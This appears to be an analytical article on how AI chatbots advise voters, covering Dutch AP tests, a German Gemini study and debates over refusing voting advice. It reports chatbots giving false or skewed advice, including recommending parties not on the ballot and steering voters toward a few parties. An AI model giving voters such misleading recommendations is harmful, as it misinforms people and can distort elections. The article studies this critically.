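Makers of AI voting aids in the Netherlands took on a harder task when they advised people on the municipal elections of March 2026. Local parties get less press coverage than national ones and often have thinner programmes, so a language model has less information about them. The AP found in a follow-up study for these elections that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, according to Erikson.

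In February, local media reported that AI voting aids were giving people in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen false information, including recommendations for parties that were not on the ballot. This is a more basic failure than any in the AP's October test, in which the chatbots chose among parties that people could vote for. A list of the parties standing in each municipality would have been enough to prevent this error.

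One of the tools, keus.nl, used Anthropic's Claude. Its maker had taken it offline by 13 March, when Heerma answered the questions that Bikker had submitted in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Heerma did not know how many people had used these tools. The association of Dutch municipalities, like the AP, had strongly advised against them, and the Electoral Council's newsletter had asked municipalities to warn their residents. Heerma advised political parties that found mistakes in a voting aid to contact its maker themselves.

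## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Nobody defends recommending a party that isn't on the ballot. The AP's October finding leaves more room for argument, starting with the test itself.

### Is the skew in the chatbots or in the test?

Most of the AP's published figures count only the party in first place. They can't reflect an answer such as "the SP and GroenLinks-PvdA suit you about equally well", and any near tie can count as a miss. So the test may well overstate how bad the advice was, but counting only first places doesn't explain why the errors favoured the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. If the chatbots had split near ties at random, about as many GroenLinks-PvdA profiles would have gone to the SP as the other way round, and both parties would have stayed near their even share of 7%.

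Real voters also ask differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. People who ask like this give a chatbot far less information than the AP's 30 or so answers, which should make a general impression count for even more. But someone who mentions that she runs a dairy farm or never misses church gives a clue pointing to the BBB or the SGP, and a questionnaire may not include that clue. It is hard to say which effect matters more, so the 56% describes the test and may be some way off the advice that real people got.

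The choice of StemWijzer and Kieskompas as the standard is also open to question. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) objects to voting aids as a measure of political bias because they contain only a few dozen statements, which experts select, and because rewording a statement can change a model's answer. Two voting aids can also rank the parties differently for the same person, depending on how they count the answers.

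However, no counting method can put another party ahead of the CDA for a voter whose answers match the CDA's exactly, so the near absence of the CDA is the AP's most robust finding. The 56% figure is a little less secure. The 100 or 200 profiles for each party must have differed somehow, and if the researchers varied the answers, two sound methods could disagree about the best match for some profiles.

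Another doubt is that the political bias a researcher finds in a model can depend on the test used. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put the questions of the Swiss voting aid Smartvote to 66 models, which clustered to the left of the Swiss parliament's midpoint. Barmettler then gave nine leading models official texts on 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no. Eight answered often enough to analyse, and most of them agreed most with parties in the centre and on the centre-right. On Smartvote they had agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points.

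This does little to weaken the AP's test. Barmettler asked the models for their own positions, whereas the AP supplied the positions and asked which party matched them. A chatbot could pass or fail the AP's test whether or not its own positions were neutral.

Chen and colleagues had eight language models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament and compared the results with the votes of 15 parties. The models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties, including the SP, the PvdD, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, and least with two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum voor Democratie. Most of the models also became less likely to support a motion when the researchers attributed it to the PVV.

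The PVV came first in the AP's test, while DENK almost never did. If the chatbots had been promoting the political leanings that Chen and colleagues found, the PVV would have come near the bottom. The comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues used small or old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Still, the result counts against the idea that the skew is a political leaning, and it fits Van der Burgt's account, in which the chatbot picks a safe-looking party at the voter's end of the spectrum.

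A full table of each profile's party and the party each chatbot named would resolve most of this disagreement, especially if someone repeated the test with reworded instructions and let the chatbots name any number of parties.

### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) avoids two of these objections by using real people's answers and taking party positions from a survey of political scientists instead of a voting aid. Its 6,022 respondents had voted in the German election of February 2025. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate against economic growth) and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for.

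As a benchmark they calculated how well every party fitted every voter:

match = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores 0 and anything else is negative. If a voter is at 9 on immigration and gives the issue an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses 10 points and a party at 3 loses 30. A voting aid of this type would recommend the party with the highest total.

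Gemini picked the best-scoring party for 68% of the respondents. For just over 50%, its choice was a closer match than the party they had voted for. It picked the same party for just over a third and a worse match for just over 12%. The average gain was 7.84 points, which is like moving about a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

The 50% is less impressive than it sounds, because people vote for many reasons, and a tool that considers only three issues has an advantage over the actual vote on those three. The benchmark picks the highest score by definition, so it can never do worse than the actual vote. By that standard, Gemini erred for all of the 12% whom it would have moved further away.

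The paper is also unclear about whether Gemini had access to people's actual votes. It states that Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but it lists the party each person had voted for among the data columns the researchers kept. If Gemini received that column, its advice may have matched people's votes more closely than it otherwise would have.

The errors were skewed here too. Gemini recommended the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, to 29% of respondents. Just under 15% of the sample said they had voted for it, and the benchmark recommended it to 19 to 20%. At least about a third of Gemini's AfD recommendations must therefore have gone to people who matched another party better, mostly the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the liberal FDP, which are also on the right. On the left, Gemini directed most of the voters who matched Die Linke to the Social Democrats, who are less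 left-wing. It recommended Die Linke to 2% of respondents, compared with 5% in the benchmark, and hardly ever named the BSW, a small party that is difficult to place on a left–right scale.

This looks very much like the vacuum-cleaner effect, though in another country and measured against a different benchmark. Gemini mostly placed people on the correct political side but chose the wrong party there. The effect was milder than in the Dutch test. Gemini chose the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens roughly as often as people in the sample had voted for them, so no large centrist party disappeared from the advice as the CDA did.

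Atkinson and Saproza offer two possible explanations. The AfD may appear more often in the training text because it gets so much attention, or Gemini may place the Christian Democrats closer to the centre on immigration than the political scientists do. The second would be a disagreement about where a party stands, which is easier to defend than choosing a party because it is well known.

Google released Gemini 3 Flash after the AP's test, so the problem did not end with the models of October 2025. But the researchers tested only this one fairly light model, and they gave it voters' preferences as numbers, 20 voters at a time. Real users type sentences, often in accounts where earlier conversations can affect the answer. Anyone with the survey data could run the same test on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and on the strongest models of late 2026.

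### Local parties before the municipal elections

The AP's follow-up test before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, which NL Times reported on 12 March, suggests that chatbots almost never recommended local parties. The test reportedly covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party. Those details come from *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email, so they deserve some caution.

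Local parties often win a significant part of the vote in these elections, so a figure below 1% would be far too low. How serious a failure that is depends on whether the AP told the chatbots where each voter lived. A chatbot can't be expected to name a party that exists in only one municipality if the prompt doesn't include the municipality, but if it does, a chatbot that can search the web should be able to find the party.

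The cause is probably simpler than it was in October. Obscurity may well explain most of why chatbots passed over a party that stands in only one town, but it can't explain why they passed over parties as old as the CDA and the SGP.

### Whether voters ask, and whether they follow

Skewed advice can affect an election only if people ask chatbots for advice and act on the answers. In the LISS survey, one in ten of the 1,220 respondents said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Young adults showed the most interest.

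de León, Votta and colleagues extrapolate this to roughly 1.8 million people. That is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, children included, and a tenth of the 13 million or so eligible voters would be nearer 1.3 million. They also point out that people tend to underreport behaviour they think others disapprove of, which would push the number back up. The question was broad, however. Someone who planned to ask what the parties want to do about housing could answer "likely" just as well as someone who wanted to be told whom to vote for.

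Dedicated voting aids probably still reach many more people than chatbots. In *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*, Carmiggelt and van de Koppel (2026) asked 3,963 eligible voters after the municipal elections whether they had used voting aids, manifestos, debates or other material from parties. They found that 19% had used none of these and that 44% of the rest had consulted a voting aid, which comes to a little over a third of the electorate. The survey did not list chatbots separately, though some respondents may have counted one as a voting aid.

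In Britain, 13% of voters used AI in 2024 to look for information that influenced their choice, according to Villamedia's *Opbeurend nieuws in verkiezingstijd*, a newsletter for Dutch journalists. It also describes a British experiment in which one group looked up election issues with chatbots and another with search engines. Both groups ended up with the same level of factual knowledge and the same number of false beliefs.

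This is reassuring about using chatbots for explanations, as Zhu recommends. It has little bearing on the AP's October finding, because a chatbot can still recommend the wrong party to a voter who has all her facts about housing policy right.

There is even less evidence on whether people follow the advice. Barmettler cites a Swiss study in which 67% of Smartvote users reported that the tool had influenced their decision, and several studies that found language models persuasive on political subjects. Neither kind of study measures how often people vote for the party a chatbot names. Smartvote's users went there to be matched with parties and candidates, and people can find a model's arguments persuasive without voting for the party it ranks first.

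The election result might show whether the chatbots' advice influenced voters. The PVV fell from 37 seats to 26 and GroenLinks-PvdA from 25 to 20. Together, these two parties made up 56% of the chatbots' first choices but won 31% of the seats. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never put first, rose from 5 seats to 18.

The election result doesn't rule out chatbot influence. Without the chatbots, the PVV might have won 25 seats. If three voters in every hundred had followed a chatbot, the resulting shift of about one and a half seats would have been hard to detect among swings of ten seats or more. JA21's rise from one seat to nine doesn't prove that the chatbots had influence, although they recommended the party surprisingly often. A party on the rise may do well both in what people write online and at the polls.

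To measure how chatbot advice affects votes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot, StemWijzer or neither shortly before an election, then ask them after the election how they voted. An ethics committee might reasonably object to sending voters to a tool known to misdirect them.

### Blocking the advice or improving it

The AP wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, but refusals have been unreliable. OpenAI wrote before the 2024 American election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly. Atkinson and Saproza nevertheless found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed.

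Refusals can also be erratic. In Barmettler's referendum test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the requests in German when it had only a short summary of the proposal, but 13% when it had the full text. In Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages, it refused 54% of the requests with the short summary. Grok refused more often in German and French when it had more text. The test asked for the model's own vote rather than advice, but a company that wants to block advice faces the same difficulty in making refusals consistent across wordings and languages.

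Outside pressure can improve a chatbot's safeguards. AlgorithmWatch reports that its research substantially improved the safeguards against election misinformation in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in German. That improvement required continued testing, and better voting advice would too.

If chatbots did consistently refuse to give voting advice, the loss to voters would depend on what they did next, which can be roughly estimated from the German figures. Out of 100 people, Gemini's advice would move about 50 closer to their party's positions and 12 further away, a net gain of 38. If all 100 got a refusal and voted as they would have anyway, that gain would be lost. If they all went to a voting aid that works like the benchmark, at least 50 would end up closer and nobody further away. By this count, refusing is the better policy if about three quarters of people, or possibly fewer, follow the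 link to a voting aid. The estimate is crude because it treats a tiny improvement like a large one and covers only three issues. The most important number, how many people would follow the link, is unknown.

Voting aids have never been good at reaching people with little education or little interest in politics, who probably have the most to gain from chatbot advice. In the German data, the predicted gain from following Gemini was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. This is a better argument for improving the advice than the self-reported gains in Zhu's study, although it comes from a simulation in which no voter read Gemini's recommendations.

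It doesn't answer the AP's worry about elections, because a tool can help most of its users and still skew the result. Suppose 3% of German voters followed Gemini. About half of them would get a closer match on the three issues, and the AfD would get roughly 0.3 percentage points more of the national vote than if the same people had used an accurate aid. The AP gives priority to the effect on the election, while defenders of chatbots give priority to the closer matches for users. More data on accuracy won't settle that disagreement as long as both effects exist.

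A different design could reduce the skew while keeping the benefits of conversation. A chatbot could ask voters about their views, explain terms such as VAT, and leave the ranking of parties to a calculation like StemWijzer's. If the skew arises when the model turns 30 answers into a party recommendation, the calculation would replace that step. The chatbot might still misread what someone meant, but the voter could check and correct the recorded answers. Somebody would have to compile a reliable table of party positions for every election, as the makers of voting aids already do. Chatbot companies have little reason to do this while the Commission's draft guidelines favour chatbots that refuse to give voting advice.
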